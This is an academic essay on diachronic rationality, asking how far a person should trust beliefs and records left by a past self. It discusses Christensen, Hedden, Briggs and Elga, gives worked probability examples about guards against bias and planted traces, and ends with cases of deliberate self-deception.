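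Christensen reasonably replies that this does not affect the intuition about fish. But it does affect what the user can later say in defence of his belief. Using the downloader is interference, even though the user's aim was accuracy, because it changes a belief without giving the later self any evidence or argument. Years later he might defend his belief about trout by citing the books he has read, as Christensen defends his belief about India, and he would be wrong about where it came from. A past self can therefore mislead a later one about the source of a belief while trying to improve the belief.

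### Giving the present self priority

Christensen's principle conflicts with Foley's priority thesis. Foley had defended a similar priority in a paper on future opinions, arguing that if a person's present and future opinions conflict, the present self has to settle the matter because nobody else can. Christensen replies that a person can judge from his present position without favouring his present opinion. Foley himself allows a person to defer to a future self whom he expects to be more reliable. Anyone who does this is using his present judgment to overrule a present opinion, so he can also use it to treat two opinions equally.

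Christensen notes that Foley allows a person to change his opinion somewhat when he has a special reason to think his other self equally reliable. They disagree only about cases where he has no such information and must rely on his general trust in himself. Christensen thinks this general trust extends to both selves, so it can't favour either.

Suppose that the murderer was either Plum or Green, and that the detective assumes, lacking better information, that he gets four out of five such cases right at any time of life. He now thinks it was Plum, so with no other evidence his credence in Plum should be 0.8. Then he finds an old entry in his own notebook naming Green. If he treats the two verdicts impartially and assumes they were independent, the 4 to 1 odds for each suspect cancel out, and his credence should fall to 0.5. On the priority thesis, it stays at 0.8. Christensen would also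 want him to move to 0.5 if he found the entry in the notebook of a stranger he had reason to think equally reliable.

When the verdicts agree, a stranger's verdict can be stronger evidence than a past self's. If the stranger studied the case separately and also named Plum, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the detective's credence to about 0.94. If the detective instead finds that he wrote "Plum" himself ten years ago, he may learn very little, because his present conviction is probably just left over from that old conclusion, and raising his credence to 0.94 would count the same opinion twice.

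### The time-slice view

Hedden goes further than Christensen. His time-slice view combines two claims, which Abelard Podgorski (2016) sets out in *A Reply to the Synchronist* before attacking one of them. *Synchronicity* is the claim that the attitudes a person should have at one time do not directly depend on the attitudes they have at other times. *Impartiality* is the claim that a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role in their reasoning as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. Peter Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes Hedden as still placing rationality in the time-slice, the person at a single time, rather than in the person who persists over time.

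Hedden first argues that being rational means believing sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and that a person's perspective at a time consists of his mental states at that time. His other argument uses a story in the style of the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine in New York scans a woman called Pre, vaporises her, and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco, called Lefty and Righty. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. Hedden points out that we can work out what Lefty should believe without settling this, because Lefty's present evidence is enough. Under conditionalization, by contrast, Pre's old credences constrain Lefty's only if Lefty is Pre.

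Lefty and Righty both seem to remember keeping Pre's diary, and they know equally well how careful Pre was. It would be strange if one of them ought to trust the diary more than the other does merely because she was the true Pre.

Hedden needs something to replace conditionalization, which requires a person to start from his earlier credences. His rule, as Cassell explains in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, uses the credences that a perfectly rational person would have before receiving any evidence. If p stands for these credences and E for all the evidence a person has now, his credence in any hypothesis H should be

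p(H | E).

Hedden's rule matches conditionalization as long as the detective forgets nothing. Suppose the ideal starting credences are the ones he had before he learned of White's alibi. If he later forgets the alibi and has no trace of it, the rule returns him to those credences, including 0.5 that White is guilty, and he has done nothing wrong by suspecting White again. If he finds a diary entry clearing White, the entry becomes part of his present evidence, and he should give it whatever weight such entries deserve.

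Cassell objects that on this rule a person's evidence can contradict itself. A proposition might seem true to someone on Monday and false on Tuesday, when she still remembers how it seemed on Monday. If both appearances give her evidence about the proposition itself, her total evidence contains the proposition and its negation, and nobody can conditionalize on that. Hedden could reply that her only evidence from Monday is that the proposition *seemed* true. Her memory would then be a report that might be mistaken, like a stranger's. But this would make it harder for the rule to match conditionalization, which treats whatever a person has learned as settled.

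Cassell also describes a rule that Christopher Meacham has offered to people who want to avoid requirements across time, though he does not endorse their view. A person should consider the various credences he might have had earlier, work out what each would recommend in the light of his present evidence, and average the results according to how likely he thinks it that he had them. If the detective is 70 per cent sure that his past self would now be at 0.9 for Plum, and 30 per cent sure that he would be at 0.2, his credence should be

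0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This rule depends only on the detective's present beliefs about his past, but it gives his past self an authority that no stranger has. Suppose he discovers that he was prejudiced against Plum. The rule requires him to consider what his prejudiced self would have concluded from that discovery, and if the prejudice was thorough, that self might have dismissed it. So a theory can make rationality depend only on the present and still be far from impartial.

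### Requirements that apply over time

Podgorski accepts Impartiality, so he agrees with Hedden about how much weight the detective's old opinions should have. But he rejects the conclusion that there are no requirements of rationality across time. He compares it to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it does not move at any single instant. Motion takes time, and Podgorski thinks that some kinds of irrationality do too. People can disobey the order "Don't move!", though not at a single instant. Even if a person's present mental states settle what he should believe now, they may not settle everything about whether he has been rational.

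In *Reasons without Humans*, James Lenman quotes a stronger version of Synchronicity from Hedden's book, according to which all requirements of rationality apply at single times. This version rules out what Podgorski wants to defend, but Hedden still needs an argument for it, because the argument about perspectives supports only the weaker version.

Podgorski proposes that the requirements across time govern processes such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes another. Conditionalization governs only the sequence of credences, so a man could satisfy it even if a series of lightning strikes rearranged his opinions in the right way. A requirement on processes would distinguish him from someone who reasoned his way to the same credences, and the careful detective from the hypnotised one, even if both detectives had been equally confident of Plum's guilt throughout. Podgorski can criticise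 how the hypnotised detective acquired his conviction and still agree with Hedden about what he should believe now that he has it.

Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing, but concedes that the general challenge might justify some requirements on processes. He thinks his view can accommodate them if they derive from more basic requirements on what to believe at each time. For instance, good reasoning might matter only because it tends to leave people with beliefs that fit their evidence. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement across time in practical reasoning, that people should fill in plans they have only partly made.

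In *Don't Stop Believing*, Jennifer Carr objects that the time-slice view is too lenient. In one of her examples, a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against his view, then unintentionally forgets all about it and remains as confident as before. Carr regards this as a standard example of irrationality, but on the time-slice view he does nothing wrong by believing what his remaining evidence supports. She also imagines a woman whose beliefs change completely and at random every minute or so. If asked where she was from, she would say Orlando, then Paris a minute later, then Guelph. At every moment her beliefs are consistent and fit the evidence she has. Hedden has to call her ideally rational, but Carr thinks she is plainly doing worse than someone whose beliefs change only when she learns something.

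Defenders of the time-slice view compare people with scrambled memories to people whose senses deceive them, who may be perfectly rational. Carr compares them to a man who has taken a drug that makes him believe contradictions, and who may be doing his best but still falls short of the ideal. Her comparison is persuasive as a judgment of how such a person's mind is working over time, but it gives the person less guidance. The man who lost the study cannot take it into account, and if the woman from Guelph learned about her condition, she would have no reason to prefer the opinions she held a minute ago to a stranger's.

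### Past selves with shared aims

Another defence of requirements across time appeals to what happens to people who violate them. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern describe someone who is 40 per cent confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30 per cent confident that it will land. Since it can land only if it launches, she is committed to being 75 per cent confident of a landing if it launches. With her present credences, she will accept bets that together win her $25 if the rover launches and lands, lose her $75 if it launches but fails to land, and cancel out if it never launches.

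The rover launches, and her confidence in a landing becomes 50 per cent instead of 75. She now thinks it fair to accept $50 for a promise to pay $100 if the rover lands. If it lands, she has won $25 and $50 and owes $100. If it does not, she has lost $75 and gained $50. Either way she is $25 worse off, and a bookmaker could add a small side bet so that she also loses if the rover never launches. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and many think that being vulnerable to one shows that the bettor's credences are irrational.

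Christensen had answered this argument in 1991 with a story that Easwaran and Stern quote. He is out shopping with his wife. He thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent, and she thinks it is 50. A bookmaker bets that it will rain, staking $1 against Christensen's $3, and that it will not, staking $2 against his wife's $2. Each spouse considers the bet fair, but the bookmaker makes $1 from the couple whatever the weather. Christensen thinks it obvious that a husband and wife may reasonably disagree about rain. If a guaranteed joint loss does not make their disagreement irrational, a guaranteed loss can't show that a person must agree with her earlier self.

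Easwaran and Stern accept the parallel but draw a different conclusion from it. They hold that a group has reason to make its credences cohere when its members share something they value and can coordinate their actions to promote it. The group may be several people or one person at different times. A person's past and present selves usually meet both conditions to a high degree, and strangers hardly meet them at all. But some groups of people have as much reason to cohere on a range of questions as most individuals do, and some past and present selves are as free to disagree as members of a group usually are. When the members can't share enough information to cohere perfectly, Easwaran and Stern think they should come as close as they can.

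On this account, the detective who burned his notes and wrote "It was Plum" has a weak claim to his later self's trust. The two could coordinate, at least in one direction, because the younger man knew exactly where the older man would look. But the younger man wanted a court to believe something false, while the older man wants to tell it the truth. They do not share an aim on the question of who committed the murder, so the older man has no more reason to fit his credences to the entry than to what Green tells him. They probably did share an interest in being right about where he kept the spare key in those years.

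### Knowing one's own motives

Even if a past opinion deserves no special weight for being one's own, people usually know much more about their past selves than about strangers. Christensen could defend his belief about India because he knew where he had gone to school and how seldom people corrected him. He would know none of this about someone whose opinion he found in a second-hand book. Foley can treat this information as a special reason to defer to a past self, while Hedden can treat it as evidence. Impartiality requires a person to judge himself and others by the same standard, but it allows him to use the additional information he has about himself.

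This extra knowledge can also make a past self less trustworthy than a stranger. Suppose the woman who is sure that a certain firm is untrustworthy has only one trace, a note in her own handwriting: "They are crooks." She remembers that she used to work there, that the job was making her ill, and that she was afraid she would go back for more money. So she had a motive to write the note whether or not it was true. A stranger who wrote the same words in his own notebook may have been careless or spiteful, but he was not trying to keep her away from the firm.

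She can use this knowledge only if she remembers how much she wanted to stay away. If she has forgotten, the note will look to her like the verdict of a sensible person who knew the firm from the inside. Gelfert remarks that other people sometimes know us better than we know ourselves, and her sister, who remembers that year, may be a better judge of the note than she is.

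## Why the past self must have had the same guards against bias

Suppose the woman who finds "They are crooks" in her own handwriting has become careful since she left the firm. Before she accepts a conclusion, she asks herself which answer she is hoping for and gets a friend to argue the other side. These habits give her good reason to trust the opinions she reaches with them. But she had neither habit in the year she wrote the note, so they are no evidence that she was right about the firm, even if she feels she can trust the note because she wrote it.

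### The argument in full

The general argument can be set out in six lines.

1. My present guards against bias are good. While they are in force, I seldom accept a conclusion for reasons unconnected with its truth.
2. A guard can improve only the reasoning that I do while it is in force.
3. I reached my past conclusion earlier, and I have only a trace of it, so I cannot put the reasoning through my present guards.
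4. So the quality of my present guards gives me reason to think I reasoned well then only if those guards, or others that I would now judge to be as good, were in force when I reasoned.
5. Even if I reasoned well, the trace is reliable only if it records what I concluded. So I also need guards against interference, and these must have been in force from the time I reasoned until now.
6. So my confidence in my present guards supports the past conclusion only if comparable guards were in force throughout, against interference as well as bad reasoning.

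Lines 4 and 5 require guards over different periods. The detective needs a guard against bad reasoning only until he reaches his verdict, but he needs a guard against interference for much longer, because he could rewrite the diary or visit a hypnotist on any later day. He could, for example, leave a dated copy of every verdict with a solicitor, so that later changes would show. The detective who shielded Green had excellent guards against bad reasoning, but nothing protected his diary from being changed.

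The argument covers only one source of support. The woman might have other grounds for believing the note, such as a later fraud conviction, and Foley's argument from consistency would support it a little in any case. Some guards are also lasting character traits. If she knows she has been hard to flatter since childhood, her resistance to flattery today is evidence that she had it then.

Line 1 needs evidence as well. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, considers the proposal that a rational person must at least trust her present credences. Her credence in a claim, given that she now has a credence of n in it, should be n, or P(A | P(A) = n) = n. He rejects this with an example in which psychologists tell him that he, like many people, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Supposing they are right about his credence, he should still put the chance below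 one in a million, since far more people have such thoughts than are Messiahs. He adds that even an ideally rational person should not be certain that she is ideally rational. The woman's trust in her guards should therefore depend on how they have performed, for instance on how often her friend has caught a mistake, and she can have observed their performance only since she adopted them.

### Reflection and its exceptions

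The best-known formal principle of trust in oneself at another time looks forward. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of *Reflection*. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ is her credence at some later time, it requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Supposing she will be 70 per cent confident of rain tomorrow, she should be 70 per cent confident of it now. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

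This is sensible advice for someone who expects to learn more and to think clearly about it. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases where it fails. In one, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not expect to fly. In another, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget the meal. Her credence that she ate spaghetti that night will then be 0.1, because she has it at one dinner in ten, but she should not doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. Replying to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind.

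Briggs proposes a *Qualified Reflection* principle, which requires a person to obey Reflection if she is certain that she will update properly and that her future evidence will be *veridical*. She updates properly if her later credence in A is the one her present credences recommend given whatever evidence she receives. Her evidence is veridical if whatever she comes to accept as evidence is true. Briggs proves the principle from the probability axioms, with some idealizing assumptions, such as that the person knows exactly what her present credences are.

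These conditions are close to competence and non-interference, though not an exact match, because people can also pick up false evidence by accident, without interference. LSQ could violate either condition. It might make its users overrate their evidence, which would be a failure of competence. Or it might give them false evidence that would justify their belief, such as an apparent memory of God announcing from the clouds that they could fly. In the second case, the users reason faultlessly from the evidence they have, like the detective who reads a diary full of invented clues.

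Few people can be certain that they will meet both conditions, so Briggs adds a principle for everyone else, *Distorted Reflection*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that if he announces heads, she will become certain of it. He will be right if he knows and has an even chance of being right if he is guessing, so the probability of heads given his announcement is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. D is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and her current credence in heads, conditional on her becoming certain of heads, should be 0.95.

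The correction can be much larger for beliefs that people rarely reach honestly. On Briggs's figures for the false-evidence version of LSQ, someone who avoids the drug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming 99 per cent confident that she can fly, and only because God really has announced it. To extend the example, suppose she also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will take the drug. Then, given that she will end up confident that she can fly, the probability that she can is about 50 per cent. If the chance that she will take the drug is 1 in 10, that probability is about 1 per cent. So even unlikely interference can ruin the evidence if it is much more likely than an honest route to the same belief.

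Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book against anyone who violates it. Briggs replies that a guaranteed loss does not always reveal an inconsistency. Believing both a claim and its negation is inconsistent, but a person who suspects that she has contradictory beliefs is only *self-doubting*, and she may well be right. Someone who violates Reflection suspects that she will mishandle her evidence later, and the bookmaker profits from that suspicion. She ought to have that suspicion if she is about to take LSQ. By the same reasoning, a person can suspect that she mishandled her evidence ten years ago without being inconsistent.

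### Deferring to an earlier credence

The detective with his diary needs a principle that looks back. *Backward reflection* applies after a change for the worse, such as forgetting or getting drunk. It requires that

P₁(A | P₀(A) = r) = r.

Under backward reflection, his credence in Plum's guilt should be 0.9 now, on the supposition that it was 0.9 before he forgot the clues. He has to decide for himself whether a change was for the worse, and if he thinks it was for the better, he should ignore this principle and keep his present opinion. Reflection and backward reflection cannot both apply to the same change unless his credences stayed the same, because each self would have to adopt the other's opinion. Backward reflection also has to exclude claims about his present state of mind, because his earlier self knew less about that than he does.

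Someone who has forgotten his earlier credence should take a weighted average of the credences he might have had, much as in Meacham's rule. So a man who has forgotten the day of his dental appointment cannot sensibly guess Wednesday while thinking that yesterday, when he still remembered, he was sure it was Tuesday.

All this assumes that he can tell whether he is now worse placed than he was. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes a distinction that shows why this can be hard. Deferring to a weather forecaster involves deferring both to her information and to her judgment, the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and handle it badly. A sober one may handle her data well but not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. Elga says that someone treats an adviser as an *expert* if he simply adopts her credences,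 and as a *guru* if he adopts the credences she would have if she also knew what he knows. If P is his credence, P′ is hers and X is his extra information, treating her as a guru means that

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

Elga uses this to repair the Reflection principle for people who expect to forget things. The woman eating spaghetti should believe what her forgetful later self would believe if someone gave her back today's information. That later self would believe she had spaghetti.

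The same formula suggests how a forgetful person should treat his past self. If the detective has learned since the murder that the laboratory was faking its results, he should believe what his younger self would have believed if he had learned this too. But a diary entry that reads "It was Plum" does not show how much of the case depended on the laboratory. He can work out what his younger self would have believed only if he also kept a record of his reasons.

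The distinction between information and judgment matters even more when the two selves had different guards against bias, because those guards are part of judgment. At fifty, the prejudiced detective has lost the clues, so he is less well informed than he was at thirty. But he has also got over his dislike of Plum and adopted better habits, so he is a better judge. If we treat these changes separately, the credence he needs is the one a fair-minded man would have formed from the clues he had at thirty. Nobody ever had that credence, so no diary can record it.

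This difficulty disappears if his guards against bias at thirty were as good as the ones he has now. In that case he has only lost information, so he can defer to his old credence, as backward reflection requires. The shared-guards condition describes when a person can use an earlier credence without correcting it.

If the guards were worse, he can try to correct the old credence by adapting Briggs's formula to the past. Suppose he finds a page on which he put Plum's guilt at 0.9, and he estimates that his dislike of Plum made such figures on average 0.2 higher than the clues warranted. His credence should then be about 0.7. To make this correction, he has to know the direction of his bias and roughly how large it was. If he thinks he was as likely to underrate the evidence as to overrate it, and by as much, his expected error is zero and he should keep the old figure. Briggs points out that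 someone in this position follows Reflection only because she lacks useful information about her errors, not because she trusts her own judgment.

Complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to an adviser with no known bias. Elga would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted that it would rain eggplants. He also notes that nobody should be certain of their ability to pick good advisers.

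### How much planted traces weaken honest ones

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why line 5 of the argument matters as much as line 4.

Suppose the present self thought a claim H was as likely to be true as false before finding the trace. Suppose also that a guarded reasoner concludes H in 90 per cent of the cases where H is true and in 10 per cent of the cases where it is false. If the trace faithfully records such a reasoner's conclusion, it is nine times as likely when H is true as when H is false, so its *likelihood ratio* is 9. Starting from even odds, this raises the present self's credence in H to 90 per cent.

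Now suppose that in a share p of cases the past self plants a trace in favour of H, whether H is true or not. The likelihood ratio becomes

((1 − p) × 0.9 + p) / ((1 − p) × 0.1 + p).

The last column of the table gives the credence the trace would support if the past self never made reasoning mistakes.

| Share of cases with a planted trace (p) | Likelihood ratio, 90 per cent reasoner | Credence in H | Credence in H, perfect reasoner |
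|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 72% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

With a perfect reasoner the ratio is 1/p, so if one case in ten has a planted trace, more careful reasoning cannot raise the ratio above 10. A person who has spent years improving her guards against bad reasoning may have done very little to make her notes to herself more reliable if she would also write a useful falsehood in them.

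Planted traces also make up a larger share of the traces favouring H than of all cases. Honest traces favour H about half the time, while planted ones always do, so about 18 per cent of the traces favouring H are planted when p is 0.1, and about 46 per cent when p is 0.3. A trace *against* H keeps its full strength, since by assumption the past self never plants one. If the detective knows that he would have lied only to protect Green, he can take an entry naming Green as seriously as if he had never lied.

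The detective who shielded Green was worse than the formula assumes, because he named Plum precisely when he knew Plum was innocent. Suppose the past self knows the truth in a share p of cases and leaves a trace of the opposite. The "+ p" then drops out of the numerator, and at p = 0.3 the credence falls to about 63 per cent instead of 72. If p is above about 0.44, the trace is evidence against H.

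A trace can lose all its value even when nobody has interfered with it. Briggs retells a story by Frank Arntzenius about monks who escort a traveller to Shangri-La. They toss a fair coin to decide whether to go by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by the mountains, the traveller keeps his memories of them. If they go by the sea, the monks replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. A traveller who crossed the mountains arrives with genuine memories of doing so, but he should be only 50 per cent confident that he did. He would have the same memories if he had gone by sea, so in the calculation they have a likelihood ratio of 1.

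So a guard against interference has to make it unlikely that the past self would have left the same trace if the conclusion had been false. It is not enough that the guard happened to work on that occasion. Even if the woman wrote her note about the firm honestly, it is no better as evidence than a lie if she would have written it whether or not it was true.

The same calculation shows that guards hardly matter when the past self had no motive for self-deception. Suppose the detective had no rule against writing falsehoods in his diary, but also had no motive to deceive himself about where he kept the spare key. If p is 0.01, the trace still supports a credence of about 89 per cent. The present self needs reason to think that bias and interference were unlikely, and the absence of temptation can provide that as well as a guard can.

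### Whether the guards must be the same ones

Different guards can prevent bias equally well. At thirty the detective might have handed over any case in which he knew a suspect, while at fifty he keeps such cases but writes out the strongest argument against somebody else. If he now thinks the old rule was as good at keeping out favouritism, he has no reason to trust his old verdicts less. Line 4 therefore allows past guards that differ from his present ones, as long as he now judges them to be as good.

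Elga's account of disagreement offers a way to make that judgment. He imagines two people who are usually equally good at judging who won a horse race. If they disagree, each should think the other equally likely to be right. But if the weather turns hot and one knows that the other cannot think clearly in the heat, he may reasonably favour his own verdict. His confidence should match how likely he would have thought he was to be the one who was right if they disagreed in those circumstances, before he formed any view about this race. If he would have put that chance at 80 per cent on a hot day, he should be 80 per cent confident now.

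Elga also applies the rule to disagreements with one's past self, such as when someone re-examines a philosophical theory she accepted years ago and is now inclined to reject it. She should set aside both her old conclusion and her recent thinking about the theory, and ask which self she would expect to be right in a disagreement of this kind. She can consider whether she has become sharper, learned something relevant or found a clear mistake in her old reasoning. The guards against bias that each self had are also relevant, because they are part of the circumstances in which that self reasoned, as the heat was for the judge of the race.

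A detective must not compare his old and new verdicts to decide whether his past or present self had the better guards against bias. Elga shows why with an example in which two equally good judges disagree about a long series of races, and one of them is 70 per cent confident each time that he is right. By the end, that judge will be nearly certain that he has the better record, although he has learned only that they often disagreed. In the same way, a detective who counts an old verdict as mistaken whenever he now rejects it will soon convince himself that his guards were poor at thirty.

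Elga does allow a person to consider how far her past and present selves agree on related questions. If they agree on most, she should give her past opinion plenty of weight. If she has since had a religious conversion or changed her mind about a whole field, she will think her past self was wrong about many related matters and should heavily discount the old opinion. He accepts that in such cases the two selves may be unable to trust each other.

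This seems right for an honest past self and an ordinary change of mind. It works less well when there may have been interference. A past self who wanted to leave a convincing false belief about Plum might also have left false beliefs about Plum's debts, his temper and his movements that night. The present self would agree with the old diary on these questions, and the more thoroughly he had been deceived, the more he would trust it. To find out what guards against bias his past self had, he needs evidence that his past self did not control. A colleague's file showing that he handed over the Harrington case because he had been at school with the victim would be better evidence than his own memory of always being scrupulous.

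On the testimony account, what he learns about his past guards against bias can strengthen or weaken his justification. The calculation about planted traces is closer to that account than to the preservation account, because p is his own estimate of the risk rather than what actually happened.

### Shared blind spots

Identical guards also have a disadvantage, because they let the same mistakes through. Suppose the detective examines the clues afresh at fifty and concludes that it was Plum, then finds an honest entry from his thirties that also names Plum. Suppose too that he began with even odds and that each conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two selves make mistakes independently, he can multiply the ratios to get 81, which supports a credence of nearly 99 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the second conclusion adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 9 and the credence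 at 90 per cent.

Most cases lie between these, and even a little overlap lowers the ratio considerably. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the second conclusion merely repeats the first, mistakes included, and that otherwise the two are independent. The ratio is then (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 43. If the chance of mere repetition is 1 in 2, the ratio is about 16. When both selves are wrong, the second has usually repeated the first's mistake, since two independent mistakes on the same question are rare.

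Elga says that if 99 people whom someone regards as his equals at arithmetic all reach an answer different from his, he should become extremely confident that they are right. In a note he adds that how much their agreement counts depends on how independently they reached their conclusions. When a person checks her own sum 99 times by the same method, the checks are much less independent, because if she habitually forgets to carry a 1, she may forget every time.

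The detective's two selves might share a blind spot of this kind. Perhaps he has always asked himself whether he dislikes a suspect, but never whether he fears one. If White used to frighten him, his guards would not have stopped him from overlooking White at thirty, and would not stop him from doing so again at fifty. The old entry would seem to confirm his new verdict, and he would have no reason to suspect that both had the same fault.

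The shared-guards argument is compatible with wanting a second opinion from someone with different guards, because the detective can use an old conclusion for two purposes. If he has lost the clues and needs the conclusion to replace reasoning he can no longer do, guards identical to his present ones are good enough, because the old conclusion is then about as reliable as one he might reach today. If he still has the clues and wants to check his present reasoning, a past self whose guards were equally good but worked differently is more useful. A past self who handed his friends' cases to a colleague would provide such a check, because the colleague had different friends.

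### Past selves who were laxer or stricter

The guards may also have been better or worse than the present ones. In his earlier paper on impartiality, Christensen suggests that people's confidence in their own abilities includes a belief that they tend to improve, by learning more or by thinking more carefully. Someone who believes this about himself will suppose his past self was less careful. He will often be right, but people also grow tired or complacent, and a detective who was once careful may have learned to cut corners.

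The next table, also illustrative, compares four past selves who considered H, with even prior odds on H and no interference. The *cautious* one is usefully strict. The *timid* one rarely accepts H, and is not much more likely to accept it when it is true. For each past self, the last column gives the credence the present self should have in H on learning that the past self considered H and did not accept it.

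| Past self | Concludes H when true | Concludes H when false | Credence if he concluded H | Credence if he did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As guarded as the present self | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Lax | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Cautious | 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |
| Timid | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

The cautious self's conclusion deserves more confidence than one the detective might reach today, so rejecting it because the guards were different would be a mistake. But if the cautious self considered the case against Plum and left it open, Plum may well be guilty, since that self left many true conclusions unaccepted. The lax self's accusations are weak evidence, but if even he examined the case against Plum and was not persuaded, Plum is very probably innocent. The timid self shows that a guard's value depends on how much more often it lets through true conclusions than false ones, not on its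 strictness alone.

The present self has to make these comparisons by his own standards, and those may have changed for the worse. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. (William James defended the right to believe some things without sufficient evidence.) The agnostic expects that studying there would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. Briggs says that she should not treat this future belief as a guide if she thinks the university would corrupt her standards. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence that she now misses, she should defer to the future belief. If she thinks it might do some of each, she should give the belief partial weight.

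A graduate looking back must consider the same three possibilities, but with the standards she acquired at university. If the university corrupted those standards, she may think that her agnostic younger self was merely timid. A detective who has grown careless could likewise mistake his old scruples for a beginner's nerves. He would do better to check how many of his convictions from each period the courts later overturned, since judging his old guards by his present standards will not help him much.

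## How a past self can plant a false belief

A guard against interference is worth having only if people can mislead their later selves. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin described a simple way to do this in 1988. *From Self-Deception to Self-Control* (Correia, 2014) quotes his example. Mary has an unpleasant meeting in three months and would like to miss it, so she deliberately writes a later date for it in her appointment book. Three months later, she checks the book, believes the date, and misses the meeting.

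In Mary's plan, she creates a misleading trace, she forgets that she created it, and her later self accepts it. She has almost complete control over the first step but hardly any over the other two.

### The three steps

Suppose the meeting is on 10 September and Mary writes 17 September. She needs only a few seconds to pick a plausible day and write it in her usual pen among true entries. Some false beliefs take more work to plant because several documents have to agree with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal activities and creates diary entries and emails to cover them up, expecting to forget all this within a few months. When investigators question her a year later, she consults the false records and sincerely concludes that she was not involved.

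Correia lists methods that work on the mind directly, including hypnosis and acting as if the belief were true until it becomes sincere. Pascal recommended the second method to people who wanted to believe in God, and suggested they begin by taking holy water and having Masses said.

The past self need not know that the belief is false. In an example from van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, a man has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he persuades a woman that it is because it would suit him if she thought so. The bridge is dangerous, so he has deceived her, although he did not know that what he told her was false. Mary could likewise write 17 September without ever finding out the date.

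The second step is harder because nobody can forget something by deciding to. Mary has to rely on what Mark Johnston calls "autonomous means", processes such as the ordinary fading of memory, which continue without further effort from her. Her plan can work because a written note usually lasts longer than the memory of writing it. In a commentary printed with Mele (1997), *Real self-deception*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie remarks that people are much less able to manipulate the information available to themselves at another time than to defraud somebody else. One reason is that the person being deceived knew about the plan when it was made.

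For the plan to work, Mary must forget both the real date of the meeting and that she falsified the entry. If she remembers that the meeting is on the 10th, she will assume the entry is a mistake and correct it. If she has forgotten the date but remembers falsifying the entry, she will call someone to check. The plan may still succeed if she remembers that she dreaded the meeting.

People can also fool themselves without permanently forgetting what they did. Mele discusses a woman, Ann, who set her watch a few minutes fast to make herself punctual. Weeks later, someone asks her the time, and she reads "11:10" off the dial. When the same person asks whether the watch is accurate, she remembers changing it and says that it is actually a little earlier. Mele suggests that the memory may not have been prominent in her mind when she first answered. If so, the trick worked because she didn't think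 of it at that moment, even though she could still remember it.

For the third step, Mary has to open the book and believe it. She probably will, because she keeps it to avoid having to remember dates, and it would be little use if she checked every entry. However, a colleague may mention the meeting on the 9th, or the organiser may send a reminder. Mary could delete the original invitation, but she cannot stop other people from knowing the date.

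Mary wants the false belief only to keep herself away from a meeting. The detective who shielded Green wanted his because he was a hopeless liar and would have to testify. The biologist Robert Trivers thinks self-deception evolved for much the same purpose, since people who know they are lying give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms and croaky voices. Mele points out that a liar gains nothing from keeping the truth unconsciously, since it might produce the same symptoms. The detective's diary would work better, because by the time he testifies the truth is no longer anywhere in his mind.

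### Whether a decision to believe has to be forgotten

Forgetting seems essential to Mary's plan. Several philosophers have argued that it is essential to any such plan. Cook (1987), in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, sets out their case and then tries to refute it.

Bernard Williams began by observing that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Suppose a woman could believe things at will, whether or not they were true. Presumably she would use this power only when the evidence was too weak to convince her. She would then have to regard her new belief as true while knowing that the evidence did not support it and that she could have acquired it just as easily if it had been false. Williams thought this bordered on incoherence, and he concluded that nobody could knowingly acquire a belief at will.

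Williams allowed that people can make themselves believe things indirectly, but he considered this deeply irrational and thought it could succeed only through self-deception. Jon Elster generalized the point into the principle that a person cannot believe something while also believing that she does so because she decided to. David Pears similarly held that a person carrying out such a plan must reach a stage at which he can no longer see his motive for what he is doing.

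Cook's counterexample concerns Nick, an ambitious creationist studying biology at a small fundamentalist college. He suspects that he will have no career as a biologist unless he changes his mind, and he does not want to live as a hypocrite by pretending. So he decides to believe in evolution and enrols at Harvard. He expects the prestige of his teachers, the pressure of his fellow students and the strain of writing one thing while thinking another to convert him eventually. Six years later he has a doctorate and believes in evolution. He remembers the plan, and is amused that he once thought he needed anything besides the evidence to persuade him of something so obvious.

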